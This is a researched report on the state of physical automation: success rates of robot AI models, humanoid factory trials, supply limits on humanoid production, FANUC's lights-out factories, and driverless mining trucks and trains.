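In the most informative test of π0.7, Ai and colleagues used the model to fold a T-shirt with a pair of long, heavy industrial arms, after collecting their folding data only on small, light arms. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced teleoperators who knew the small arms but had never folded a shirt with the large ones succeeded 80.6% of the time. Operators of the small arms usually tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but with the large arms the model gripped from straight above, which suited them better.

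So the model was about as good as a skilled person making their first attempts at operating an unfamiliar robot. That is impressive, though a person using their own hands would almost never fail to fold a T-shirt.

The 60 to 80% range for new tasks, or new combinations of task and robot, also comes from Ai and colleagues. They admit that they can't always tell whether a task is new, because their large dataset may contain a similar one under another name. This hardly matters to a factory owner if the robot can do the job, but it matters more for predicting how a robot will handle a breakdown that nobody has recorded.

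Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that its robots had never entered, though they had practised the same kinds of chore elsewhere. The chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job. The robots succeeded in 56% of trials, according to Market Business News. A version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour succeeded in 9%.

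Older results from two larger companies support the same conclusion. In March 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini Robotics model, after extra training on thousands of demonstrations per task, had an average success rate of 79% on a set of long jobs such as folding an origami fox. That month, NVIDIA reported that its humanoid model, GR00T N1, averaged 76.8% on a set of tabletop tasks, compared with 46.4% for a model trained from scratch. With a tenth of the demonstrations, the rates were 42.6% and 10.2%. General training seems to help most when there are few examples of the specific job.

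The companies ran all these tests themselves. Outsiders have usually found lower scores. In 2025 Jie Wang and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried an earlier Physical Intelligence model on their own robot, without further training. Over more than 300 trials, it got about 42% of the way through its tasks on average. In that year's BEHAVIOR Challenge, which simulated 50 household jobs, the winning team scored 26%, including credit for partly finished work. Both tests are older than π0.7, so they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Outside testing of newer models should become easier, because since October 2026 firms in a test programme have been able to train Physical Intelligence's latest models on their own data and run them on their own robots (Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026)).

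### Robots at paid work

The best-known factory trial of a humanoid took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. BMW says that over ten months Figure's previous model, Figure 02, moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding in about 1,250 hours of operation. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* puts this at about one part every 50 seconds. It adds that the robot did only this task, in an area prepared for it, and that carmakers rarely publish how long a person would take. BMW also had to add safety barriers and improve its 5G coverage. It was still satisfied enough to expand its humanoid tests in Spartanburg and Leipzig in 2026, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026).

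At a Chinese wheel-bearing factory, about a dozen of Leju Robotics' Kuavo humanoids load parts into machines. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that a robot takes 35 to 40 seconds per part and a skilled worker about 15. A fixed robot arm can do it in 10 but is harder to adapt when a small factory keeps switching products. The humanoids needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily.

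In a year the Kuavos handled more than 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours, with a success rate above 98%. That is about one part a minute, so the 1,000 hours must be the total for all the robots, and each worked for only about 80 hours in the year, or two working weeks. A failure rate of just under 2% would mean more than one mishandled part an hour. That is tolerable for loading bearings with workers close by, but a robot servicing an etching tool could ruin a batch of wafers with one mistake.

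Robots that don't look human are doing similar work. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence reported that Ultra, which makes packing robots, had used a Physical Intelligence model to pack real orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) gives Ultra's speed as 165 packages an hour, and says that a robot from Weave Robotics ran autonomously 92% of the time at a laundry. Weave also found that including its own data in the model's general training halved interventions. All of these numbers come from the companies involved.

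Loading, packing and folding are among the easier factory jobs. City News Service reports that humanoids will probably need at least another eight years before they can do wiring, welding, painting and polishing in car plants. Programmed robot arms already do much of the welding and painting, but people still install most of the wiring because cables bend unpredictably. Renault, which has 11,000 conventional robots, calls human dexterity and quick decisions irreplaceable, but it plans to have 350 humanoids at work by the end of 2027.

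AGIBOT, a Chinese maker of humanoids, has proposed a better way of measuring such fleets, which PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* describes. It multiplies three numbers:

effective hours = active robots × autonomous hours per robot × output compared with a benchmark

Ten robots that each work 8 hours without help at 40% of a skilled worker's speed, about what the Kuavos manage, would deliver 32 effective hours. O’Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, points out that the hours a robot is switched on often include time lost to interventions, resets and pauses to cool down. AGIBOT's measure excludes that time if companies count honestly. But it doesn't subtract the hours people spend helping, so a fleet that kept several technicians busy could still score well.

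Companies also differ in how open they are about teleoperation. 1X, which makes the NEO home robot, tells buyers they can schedule a remote expert for tasks the robot can't do alone. Tesla was less clear at a company event in October 2024, where its Optimus humanoids served drinks and chatted with guests. News reports later revealed that people had controlled some of this remotely. A short video is therefore weak evidence of what a robot can reliably do by itself, unless the company says who was in control and how many attempts it took.

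### Are bodies or brains holding robots back?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that humanoid companies are training their robots on the wrong data. Figure and Tesla rely heavily on videos of people using their hands, and video doesn't record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

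Supporters of video training point out that enough data solved speech recognition, image labelling and language. Brooks replies that in each case engineers could build on existing ways of recording what matters to people. For example, telephone companies had already worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs, and writing had already turned language into symbols. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. He also thinks people carry out a plan and use touch to adjust it, while most robots learn to turn what they sense directly into actions. He expects it to take more than ten years for anyone to profit from humanoids with even minimal dexterity. Brooks's own company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

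Damon Binder takes the opposite view in AI Frontiers, arguing that hardware is not the bottleneck because people already do skilled work through simple machines. They have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the 1940s, and surgeons now operate through robots. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable. Binder reasons that an AI with equally good control should be able to do as much with a hook as a person can. Factories could also bolt tools such as screwdrivers directly onto robot arms, so the robots wouldn't need to hold them.

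Binder's examples show that a robot can work without sensitive fingertips, but not that it can work without any sense of force. Someone with a split hook feels the pull of the cable through a shoulder harness, and usually has another hand. Many early nuclear manipulators had mechanical linkages that let the operator feel resistance. But sensing force in an arm's joints is much easier than covering its fingers with thousands of sensors, so Binder's conclusion may still hold.

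The recent results also support Binder more than Brooks, though not on every point. Laundry is poor evidence because towels and T-shirts need only a simple pinch and a precision of one to three centimetres, according to Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes. Making espresso is better evidence because the robot has to press down the coffee and lock a metal holder into the machine. Physical Intelligence's robot did this with two-fingered grippers, cameras and joint positions. Holson had also proposed fifteen chores as a "robot Olympics" to show what humanoids couldn't do. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence announced that it had solved a series of such challenges. Its tests included making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a shirt inside out.

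Video has also turned out to be more useful than Brooks expected. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* that Figure planned to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. Adding this kind of human data, while keeping the rest of the training the same, raised the robots' success rate from 9% to 56%. But the tasks, tidying and bed-making, need little force or precision, and the robots still failed almost half the time.

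Having a person operate the same robot helps separate the two explanations. If the person can do the job and the AI can't, the problem is the AI's control. If both fail equally often, as with the T-shirts and the industrial arms, better control may not help much unless it exceeds what a person can do through that machine. But the operators would probably have improved with more practice, so equal failure rates don't prove that the arms were at their limit.

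For loading, packing and tidying, control still looks like the main obstacle. Touch probably matters more for repair. Brooks's example is reaching into a bag and finding the right object without seeing it, much as a technician feels for a bolt behind a pump. A camera on the robot's wrist could reduce the need for touch, and engineers could redesign machines to make the bolts easier to reach. But a closed loop would start with many existing machines that people designed for human hands.

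Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot, because one twice as tall as today's small models needs at least eight times as much energy to keep its balance and can hit someone very hard if it falls. This warning matters less at a site with no people, but a falling robot could still break equipment, so wheels make sense wherever the floor is flat.

### Batteries, breakdowns and worn fingers

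Most humanoids run for a few hours on a charge. Unitree, a Chinese maker, lists about two hours for its small G1, and Boston Dynamics lists four for Atlas, which can change its own batteries. Without spare batteries, a robot that works for two hours and then charges for two would be idle half the time, so a factory would need twice as many robots, which is more an expense than a barrier. Heat may be harder to deal with, since motors packed tightly into a limb can't cool easily. AGIBOT cools its robots' joints with liquid.

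How often the robots break down is a bigger unknown. City News Service reports that the Kuavo's mean time between failures meets the required standard, but a bearing factory with technicians on hand can set a fairly low standard. BMW's 1,250 hours is 52 days of continuous running. Even if a robot ran that long without failing, that would show with 95% confidence only that its mean time between failures is above about 417 hours, or 17 days, assuming failures occur at random at a constant rate. Makers of conventional industrial arms commonly quote tens of thousands of hours.

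Hands are likely to wear out first, because they contain many small moving parts and take most of the impacts. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use, which is why most factory robots still have two parallel fingers or suction cups. Figure reported that the forearm failed most often in its BMW trial, because it packs motors and moving cables into a small space. At the pace of that trial, a robot working around the clock would pick up about 630,000 parts a year, seven times as many as Figure's robot handled in ten months. Fingers that lasted for a million grasps would need replacing after about 19 months, and people or machines would have to make and fit the new ones.

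## How are robots made, and do robots make them?

Robots already do much of the work of making robots. They machine and paint parts, carry them between stations and test finished products. People still do much of the final assembly, especially of humanoids, and they set up and repair the machines that make the parts. Humanoid makers also buy many of their components from specialists, so a humanoid factory without workers would still depend on workers in other factories.

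### The parts of a humanoid

A humanoid is mostly a set of actuators on a metal and plastic frame. The actuator at a hip or elbow usually combines an electric motor, a reducer, and sensors for the joint's angle and force. Machines make the motor by stamping thin steel sheets, stacking them into a core, winding copper wire around it and fitting magnets to the part that spins. A motor small enough for a joint spins fast but produces little torque, so the reducer trades speed for torque.

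One common reducer, the strain wave gear, has a thin, flexible steel cup with teeth on its outside, set in a rigid ring with slightly more teeth on its inside. The motor turns an oval plug in the cup, which presses the two sets of teeth together at opposite ends of the oval. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each turn of the plug moves the cup back by two teeth, so the joint turns once for every 100 turns of the motor. Torque rises a hundredfold, minus losses to friction. The cup has to bend millions of times without cracking, and its teeth have to be accurate to within micrometres.

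Some robot joints use a planetary roller screw, which turns rotation into a straight push or pull. Threaded rollers between the screw's shaft and nut share the load.

Denain and Rivière (2026) worked out which parts would run out first if companies tried to make far more humanoids. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, they divided the world's annual output of each part by the number in one fairly simple humanoid. The last column below shows their results, and the other columns describe common industry practice.

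| Part | How factories make it | What people often still do | Humanoids a year that existing output could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducers | Cut, harden and grind steel gears | Set up machines, match gears, trace faults | 500,000 |
| Torque sensors | Bond strain gauges to metal that bends slightly | Bonding and calibration | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | Grind threads in hardened steel | Set-up and inspection | 1.5 million |
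| Motion controllers and other computers | Mount chips on circuit boards | Connect cables, repair boards | 3.75 million (motion controllers) |
| Servo motors | Stamp, wind and assemble | Connect wires, especially in small batches | 4.5 million |
| Cameras and motion sensors | Make chips in fabs and package them | Maintain the equipment | Not a limit |
| Batteries | Coat foils, form cells, weld cells into packs | Maintain the line, wire the packs | Not a limit |
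| Frame and wiring | Cast, mould or machine the frame; bundle cables | Make and fit the cable bundles | No limit from wiring |

Reducers set the lowest limit, at 500,000 humanoids a year. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and each humanoid in the calculation needs six. Cycloidal reducers, another type, set the same limit, with 2 million made a year and four needed per robot.

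The practical limit is lower because other machines need reducers too. A six-jointed industrial arm uses about six, so making 570,000 arms a year would take about 3.4 million of the roughly 17 million reducers that factories make. Hands with many motorised fingers could also triple the number each humanoid needs. But making reducers doesn't require cleanrooms or nanometre precision, and Chinese companies are already expanding production, so this limit should be much easier to raise than the supply of EUV machines.

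Many other parts also come from China. Xataka's *Cada dato que conocemos sobre el dominio de mercado de China* cites McKinsey's estimates that the country controls up to 90% of the permanent magnets used in rotary actuators and about 40% of the precision bearings and sensors. Tesla's Optimus would reportedly cost almost three times as much without Chinese parts.

### How many robots companies make

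Denain and Rivière estimated production in 2025 and how fast it had grown since 2022:

| Type | Production in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If humanoid production kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière consider this trend weak evidence. Growing from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also wanted humanoids for research or marketing, and a company that buys one for marketing has little reason to buy a hundred more.

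Humanoid robot shipments continued to grow in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year and projects over 50,000 for the full year. That would be about 3.1 times the 2025 total, equivalent to doubling every seven months or a little longer. The firm later counted over 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total above 38,000, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026).

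Most of these humanoids are still not used in factories. Entertainment, research and the collection of training data accounted for over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, manufacturing for 13% and logistics for 5%. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from places such as theme parks and shops, while factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

Counts of humanoid robot shipments are uncertain. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports one research firm's total of 19,100 worldwide and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports another Chinese industry body's figure of over 40,000 for China. Trade bodies benefit from making their industry look large, so the research firms'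 lower figures are probably safer to use.

Production at AGIBOT, the largest maker, has grown more steadily than the totals suggest. Xataka reports that the company took about a year to go from 1,000 robots to 5,000, then only three months to reach 10,000. It had made 15,000 by June 2026 and 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*. So it was still making about 5,000 every three months, well below what it would have made if its output had doubled every six months.

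The number of robotic arms may be growing faster than Epoch's trend, which works out at about 9% a year. China's statistics bureau counted 635,056 industrial robots made there between January and July 2026, up 28.5% on the year before (Kiến Thức's *Trung Quốc biến robot trở thành công nhân trong nhà máy*). That count is higher than Epoch's worldwide figure for arms in all of 2025, so the bureau probably uses a wider definition.

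### How many could they make by 2030?

Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough to cause a surge in demand at the end of 2027, looking first at past surges. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during mobilisation, so the yearly growth factor rose about 2.2-fold. In the cases most like robotics, it rose 1.4-fold to 2.2-fold.

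They assume that by the end of 2027 companies would be making 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling output every nine months, which is about 2.5-fold growth a year. The surge would raise annual growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. After three years at those rates, companies would be making 9 to 33 million humanoids a year, which they give as roughly 10 to 30 million.

Their second method, based on factories and parts, gives lower numbers. Building a new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months, or six to nine at best. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. Converting an American car plant can take six to ten months. Companies would therefore spend much of 2028 building factories, while reducer makers also expanded. Denain and Rivière conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer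 production expands aggressively. More than 15 million would need things to go unusually well.

Tesla's target is much more ambitious. Elon Musk is aiming for 20,000 Optimus robots a week towards the end of 2027, and the company has converted car assembly areas in Fremont, California, to make them, according to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica*. That is over a million a year, about twice what existing reducer production could support and five times what Denain and Rivière assume for the whole world at that date. Musk warned investors that growth would be slow. Tesla will use the robots it makes in 2026 internally, for testing and data collection.

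Epoch's estimate of the workers needed also looks optimistic. Denain and Rivière think factories making 10 million humanoids a year might employ 40,000 to 120,000 people. But Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker, plans to have 500 staff at its RoboFab plant for a target of 10,000 robots a year. At that ratio, 10 million robots would take 500,000 people. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, that is 100 hours of labour per robot, compared with 24 at Epoch's highest figure. Larger factories should be more efficient, but they would have to cut labour per robot by about three quarters to match that figure.

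The study mostly leaves out robots that help build more robots. These robots could reduce the need for workers and speed up growth once there were enough of them.

### Humanoid factories that use humanoids

On 12 September 2026, the Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou that it promotes as "robots making robots". The plant is designed to make 10,000 humanoids a year, finishing one every ten minutes (Gasgoo, *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes*, 2026). Ten minutes is the interval between finished robots, not the time it takes to build one (MixNews, *Роботы делают роботов*, 2026). Each robot spends over four hours in testing alone, so at full speed the plant would always be testing at least 24 robots.

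At one robot every ten minutes, making 10,000 takes about 1,700 hours, which is less than a year of single day shifts. The same line could make over 52,000 a year if it ran around the clock. UBTECH may not expect to sell that many, but running a single shift would also make sense if the plant depends on people.

The humanoids at Liuzhou load and unload pallets and bring materials to the line (曹 2026, *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf*). Final assembly relies on other equipment, including rotating workbenches, lifting aids and collaborative robots, which are arms designed to work safely beside people. These arms help workers tighten the more than 2,000 screws in each humanoid (Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*). At full speed, the plant would need to drive more than three screws a second. MixNews reports that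 UBTECH hasn't disclosed how much of the work its robots do by themselves.

Figure planned from the start to have its own humanoids carry materials and help with assembly at BotQ, its California factory. By April 2026, BotQ had delivered over 350 Figure 03 robots and had gone from making one a day to one an hour, according to a company post quoted in eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone*. Running nonstop at that rate, it would make 8,760 robots a year, below the first line's stated capacity of 12,000.

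Figure says its production software connects more than 150 workstations. If each had one worker and the factory finished a robot every hour, each robot would take about 150 hours of labour. That is similar to RoboFab's planned 100 hours, but Figure may not staff every station.

BotQ assembles its own actuators, batteries and electronics, but Figure buys the individual components from suppliers around the world. Even if a humanoid did all the assembly there, it would, like the cube robot, still be copying itself from parts made elsewhere.

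Mass production also changes how suppliers make the parts. According to Figure's *BotQ*, parts that once took over a week on a computer-controlled cutting machine now take under 20 seconds with steel moulds. But somebody has to make the moulds, and a change to the robot's design may require new ones.

### How far FANUC has got

FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robot arms, has automated much more of its parts production. According to FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, its robots cast and trim metal parts for motors, paint robot parts, and carry out every step in making servo amplifiers, the units that power the motors. FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes a plant, opened in June 2024, that automates the production of motor shafts and flanges from raw material supply to shipping. The machines there can also change the jaws that grip the metal.

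It is less clear who assembles the arms. FANUC says finished robots move automatically to a test area and run through their tests, but it doesn't describe how they are assembled. The trade publication Industrial Automation India says robots do the assembly, while people mainly handle system design, programming, preventive maintenance and supervision. In 2021 the head of FANUC Europe called the company's production "almost completely automated and robotised" (Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021)). But at the plants where FANUC makes its moulding and cutting machines, workers and collaborative robots work together to assemble the heavy parts.

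FANUC doesn't give a headcount for these factories, but the whole company has roughly 10,000 employees, including researchers, sales staff and service technicians. Its robots help to make the motors, amplifiers and metal parts of other robots, but FANUC buys some of the most precise parts from other manufacturers. For example, Nabtesco, a Japanese specialist, supplies many of its reducers.

### What a dark factory leaves to people

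A "dark" or "lights-out" factory can run with nobody inside, and so doesn't need lights. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes one of the best-documented examples, a plant that has made parts for robot arms since 2018. Its 13 groups of machines, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots, run unattended for long periods. A robot uses a camera to find a piece of metal in a bin and loads it into a machine tool. Later, a large robot holds the machined part while a small one removes the rough edges. A conveyor then takes the parts to the robot factory next door.

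Small stoppages are a serious problem when nobody is there to clear them. Suppose a robot tries to load one part every three minutes, and its camera fails to locate 1% of them. Over a 60-hour weekend, it would attempt 1,200 parts and fail about 12 times, and the first failure could stop production until Monday. If the robot retries after each failure, and the retry also has a 1% chance of failing, the expected number of stoppages falls to 0.12 per weekend, or about one every eight weekends. The Tsukuba plant uses automatic retries like this. They help when a second attempt can succeed where the first failed, but not when the camera is broken.

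The FANUC factory still needs people. FANUC says that visual inspection and checking screws are difficult to automate, and that it monitors the building's temperature partly to protect workers from heatstroke. Cutting tools also wear out and machines break, so running unattended for a weekend shows only that the factory can go that long without repairs.

It has taken FANUC a long time to reduce the number of people needed to make the metal cabinets for its robot controllers. It opened a plant for this in 2000, which FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* calls its first attempt at full automation. Small stoppages remained a problem, so FANUC changed the layout and added cameras in a second building in 2011, and added more automatic checks in a third in 2016. When it renewed the first building in 2022, it replaced some cables with wireless devices and automated the cleaning of the metal-shaping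 dies. Even then, it aimed to run the equipment for long hours "with minimal staff".

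## How far can mines and refineries run by themselves?

The steel, copper and magnets in a robot start as ore. Driverless trucks already carry rock around the clock at open-pit mines on several continents, and driverless trains take iron ore to port in Western Australia. Refineries have run under automatic control for decades. But people still place explosives, repair equipment and deal with unexpected rock conditions. As ore grades fall, each tonne of metal takes more of this work.

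### From exploration to metal

The table describes the most advanced sites. Most mines have much less automation.

| Step | What machines do | What people do remotely | What people do on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Analyse surveys, suggest where to drill | Review the data | Run drill rigs, collect rock samples |
| Drilling blast holes | Move between holes and drill them to a plan | Supervise several drills | Replace worn bits, free stuck rods |
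| Blasting | Calculate charges and timing | Fire the blast | Load holes, place detonators, look for misfires |
| Loading | Help to fill the bucket | Control some excavators and underground loaders | Operate most excavators |
| Hauling | Drive, tip the load and return | Monitor trucks, restart stopped ones | Repair trucks and roads |
| Crushing | Run crushers and conveyors | Break up stuck rocks with a hydraulic hammer | Replace worn linings, remove scrap metal |
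| Concentrating | Adjust grinding and the chemicals that separate the mineral | Set targets, respond to alarms | Fix pumps, clear pipes |
| Smelting | Control heat, air and feed | Watch from a control room | Open and plug the furnace, replace its bricks |
| Refining | Control flow, temperature and electric current | Set targets, respond to alarms | Find short circuits, replace corroded parts |

AI is most useful at the start of this process, when geologists look for buried ore using old drilling records, soil samples and small variations in gravity and magnetism. A machine-learning model can combine these data to estimate how likely each spot is to contain ore. It can also show where its estimates are least certain, which helps geologists choose where drilling would teach them the most. KoBold Metals, an American company that uses this method, announced over half a billion dollars of new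 funding in January 2025. Its best-known project, the Mingomba copper deposit in Zambia, is weak evidence for the method because earlier explorers had already found copper there. A better test would be to drill targets chosen by AI and by geologists in the same area and compare the results. Whichever way the target is chosen, a crew still has to set up the rig and bring up the rock.

Blasting is much more manual than the drilling before it. Workers pump explosive into each hole and add a detonator. Wireless detonators remove the need to connect wires, and some vehicles have a charging arm that lets a worker stay in the cab. After the blast, somebody has to look for charges that didn't explode, because an excavator could set one off.

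Loading is also hard to automate because broken rock forms a different pile every time. In *Mining Without Drivers*, XCMG, a Chinese company that makes driverless trucks, describes unmanned excavators, drilling rigs and loaders as its next step.

### How a truck drives itself

A driverless truck follows a digital map of the mine's roads, loading areas and dumps. It finds its position with satellite navigation, usually corrected by signals from a fixed station nearby. Motion sensors help when reception is poor. Lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and cameras detect obstacles. Central dispatch software gives the truck a destination and a route, and keeps other trucks off the stretch of road it is about to use. In many mines, the excavator's operator marks where the truck should stop and signals when it is full.

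The map has to change constantly, because every load moves the edge of the dump. Huawei's *World's First Fleet of 100 5G-A Autonomous Electric Mining Trucks Launched* explains that the trucks at Yimin, a coal mine in Inner Mongolia, collect data for a shared map that updates within minutes. Their sensors reliably detect objects up to 40 metres away in heavy snow, in sandstorms and at night. That limits their speed. The distance a truck needs to stop is:

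distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Suppose a truck takes half a second to react, then slows by 2 metres per second every second. At Yimin's top speed of 50 km/h, it needs 55 metres to stop, which is too far in bad weather. At 40 km/h, it needs 36 metres. Bad weather therefore reduces a mine's output even if the trucks keep running, because they have to drive more slowly.

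Trucks also lose time at junctions. *Cooperative Right-of-Way Assignment for Autonomous Mining Trucks* (2026) describes a system that uses reinforcement learning to decide which truck goes first, taking into account traffic at neighbouring junctions. The researchers tested it in simulation and at a large mine in Inner Mongolia.

Komatsu, a Japanese equipment maker, introduced the first commercial driverless haulage system in 2008, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Mining giant Komatsu reaches 1,000th autonomous haul truck*. That was years before driverless taxis carried paying passengers. Mines are easier because they can keep the public out. Playtech's *Trei milioane de tone mutate fără niciun șofer* (2026) notes that a mine truck repeats the same route hundreds of times and never meets a child crossing the road. The mine can also train everyone who drives there and fit their vehicles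 with transmitters that send their positions to the trucks. A truck can stop whenever it can't interpret something, whereas a taxi that did this often would block the street.

Mines also had more to gain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report in *白云鄂博铁矿 5G 网络条件下无人驾驶系统* that each truck at the Bayan Obo iron mine in Inner Mongolia usually needed three or four drivers to cover all its shifts. Many of the drivers were getting old, and few young people wanted the job.

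These trucks, which the industry calls autonomous, are strictly speaking only automated, because a person has to help when one meets a problem it can't resolve. At Heidaigou, another Inner Mongolian coal mine, a man who had driven mining trucks for 20 years now sits several kilometres from the pit, watching the trucks and intervening when necessary (Soha's *Phát hiện 100 xe tải không người lái nối đuôi nhau* (2026)). The mine's 100 driverless trucks reduce the number of people needed on site each day by about 300.

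### How many there are

GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 autonomous trucks at surface mines worldwide in July 2026, including 3,843 in China. The count includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which have the necessary equipment but may still have drivers. A year earlier, GlobalData had counted 2,090 in China, 1,024 in Australia, 344 in Canada and 208 in Chile, according to the trade site Mining Technology. The Chinese fleet therefore grew by 84% in a year, and the fleet in the rest of the world by at most 17%.

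The true Chinese number may be higher. Economic Daily's *无人驾驶矿卡加快规模化落地* (2026) reports that suppliers in China had shipped nearly 8,500 driverless systems by the end of June. Some may not be in use yet, and others may have worn out. But one supplier, EACON, says it had more than 3,100 trucks running then, which would be over half of GlobalData's worldwide count.

Even so, few mining machines are driverless. Mining Technology reports that GlobalData estimated 4.2% of trucks, surface drills and underground loaders were autonomous, autonomous-ready or remotely controlled.

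A mine usually takes years to build up a large autonomous fleet. At Roy Hill, an iron ore mine in Western Australia, the operator and its supplier Epiroc have converted 78 trucks to run autonomously, and these have moved more than 500 million tonnes. The first 100 million tonnes took over three years and the most recent 100 million took five months, according to company figures in The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*. New projects still start cautiously. Six converted trucks at an Australian gold mine ran only on the day shift when they began working without safety drivers in July 2026 (EACON's *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026)).

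### Yimin's electric fleet

Huaneng, the state-owned power company that operates Yimin, began trials in 2020 with converted diesel trucks. In May 2025 it put 100 cabless battery-powered trucks to work, each able to carry 90 tonnes. Mining Technology reports that a station changes their batteries automatically in about five minutes, with a success rate of over 98%. If each truck changed its battery four times a day, a 98% success rate would still mean eight failed changes a day across the fleet.

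The mine used to need around 300 trucks and 1,200 drivers to run day and night. Kenh14's *Phát hiện 300 xe tải không người lái chạy êm ru*, which retells a South China Morning Post report, says the electric fleet replaced nearly 270 drivers but cut only about 220 jobs. That leaves around 50 people in maintenance and support, or one for every two trucks. Hindustan Times' *Chinese businesses of all stripes are turning to Huawei* reports that a smaller number, 120 workers, moved to jobs outside the pit.

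Huaneng's claims about cost seem to conflict. Kenh14 reports that the trucks move a cubic metre of coal or rock for about 6.5 yuan, roughly half the 12 to 14 yuan for conventional trucks. But Soha's *Phát hiện 100 xe tải không người lái, không buồng lái* puts the saving at 13.3% compared with hiring contractors. Both could be right if contractors charged about 7.5 yuan, in which case the trucks may save little for a mine that already uses contractors.

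The output figures also need to be read with care. By the end of 2025 the fleet was reportedly moving over 100,000 cubic metres a day, with more than 90% of the trucks in service on an average day, but its total after more than a year was about 28 million cubic metres, or less than 77,000 a day on average. Huaneng says each truck does 120% of the work of a human-driven one (Huanqiu). At Shengli East No. 2, a coal mine with a larger fleet of 260 driverless trucks, a member of the project's management staff told Economic Daily that they were only about as efficient as trucks with drivers. The newspaper also reported that driverless mining trucks in general still have trouble with extreme weather and damaged roads.

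Huaneng planned to have 300 of these trucks at Yimin by 2026. Kenh14 reports that the company still expected to reach that number by the end of the year, while Hindustan Times describes a plan to add 300 over three years. According to Kenh14, a manager at the mine says technology is no longer the main obstacle to copying the project elsewhere. Yimin has a power station next door, but many other mines lack a reliable enough electricity supply.

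### Collisions

Transport caused half of Yimin's safety incidents before the new fleet arrived, so taking drivers out of trucks should prevent many injuries. Caterpillar, the American equipment maker, said in 2022 that its driverless trucks had travelled nearly 200 million kilometres in nine years without an injury that caused anyone to miss work (Construction Equipment Guide's *Milestone* (2022)).

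Driverless trucks have still had collisions. In 2014 a driverless truck turned into the path of a water truck at BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia, and the water truck's driver suffered minor injuries. Two driverless trucks collided at the same mine in 2019 after heavy rain made the road slippery. That year a driverless truck also hit a parked one at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine after a communications failure.

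Nobody was in the trucks in the 2019 collisions, which is a safety benefit. But a closed loop would still need a way to tow away and repair the damaged trucks.

### Driverless trains and a control room in Perth

Rio Tinto has automated more of the process from pit to port than most mining companies. In the Pilbara region of Western Australia, it has more than 300 driverless trucks, along with automated drills and trains. Staff at an operations centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, coordinate the mines, railway and ports around the clock.

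Rio Tinto's ore trains in the Pilbara are about 2.4 kilometres long and carry about 28,000 tonnes each. Controllers in Perth set the route, and an onboard computer controls the speed and brakes. Cameras watch the level crossings. In 2024 the company shipped about 329 million tonnes from the region, equivalent to roughly 32 full trains a day.

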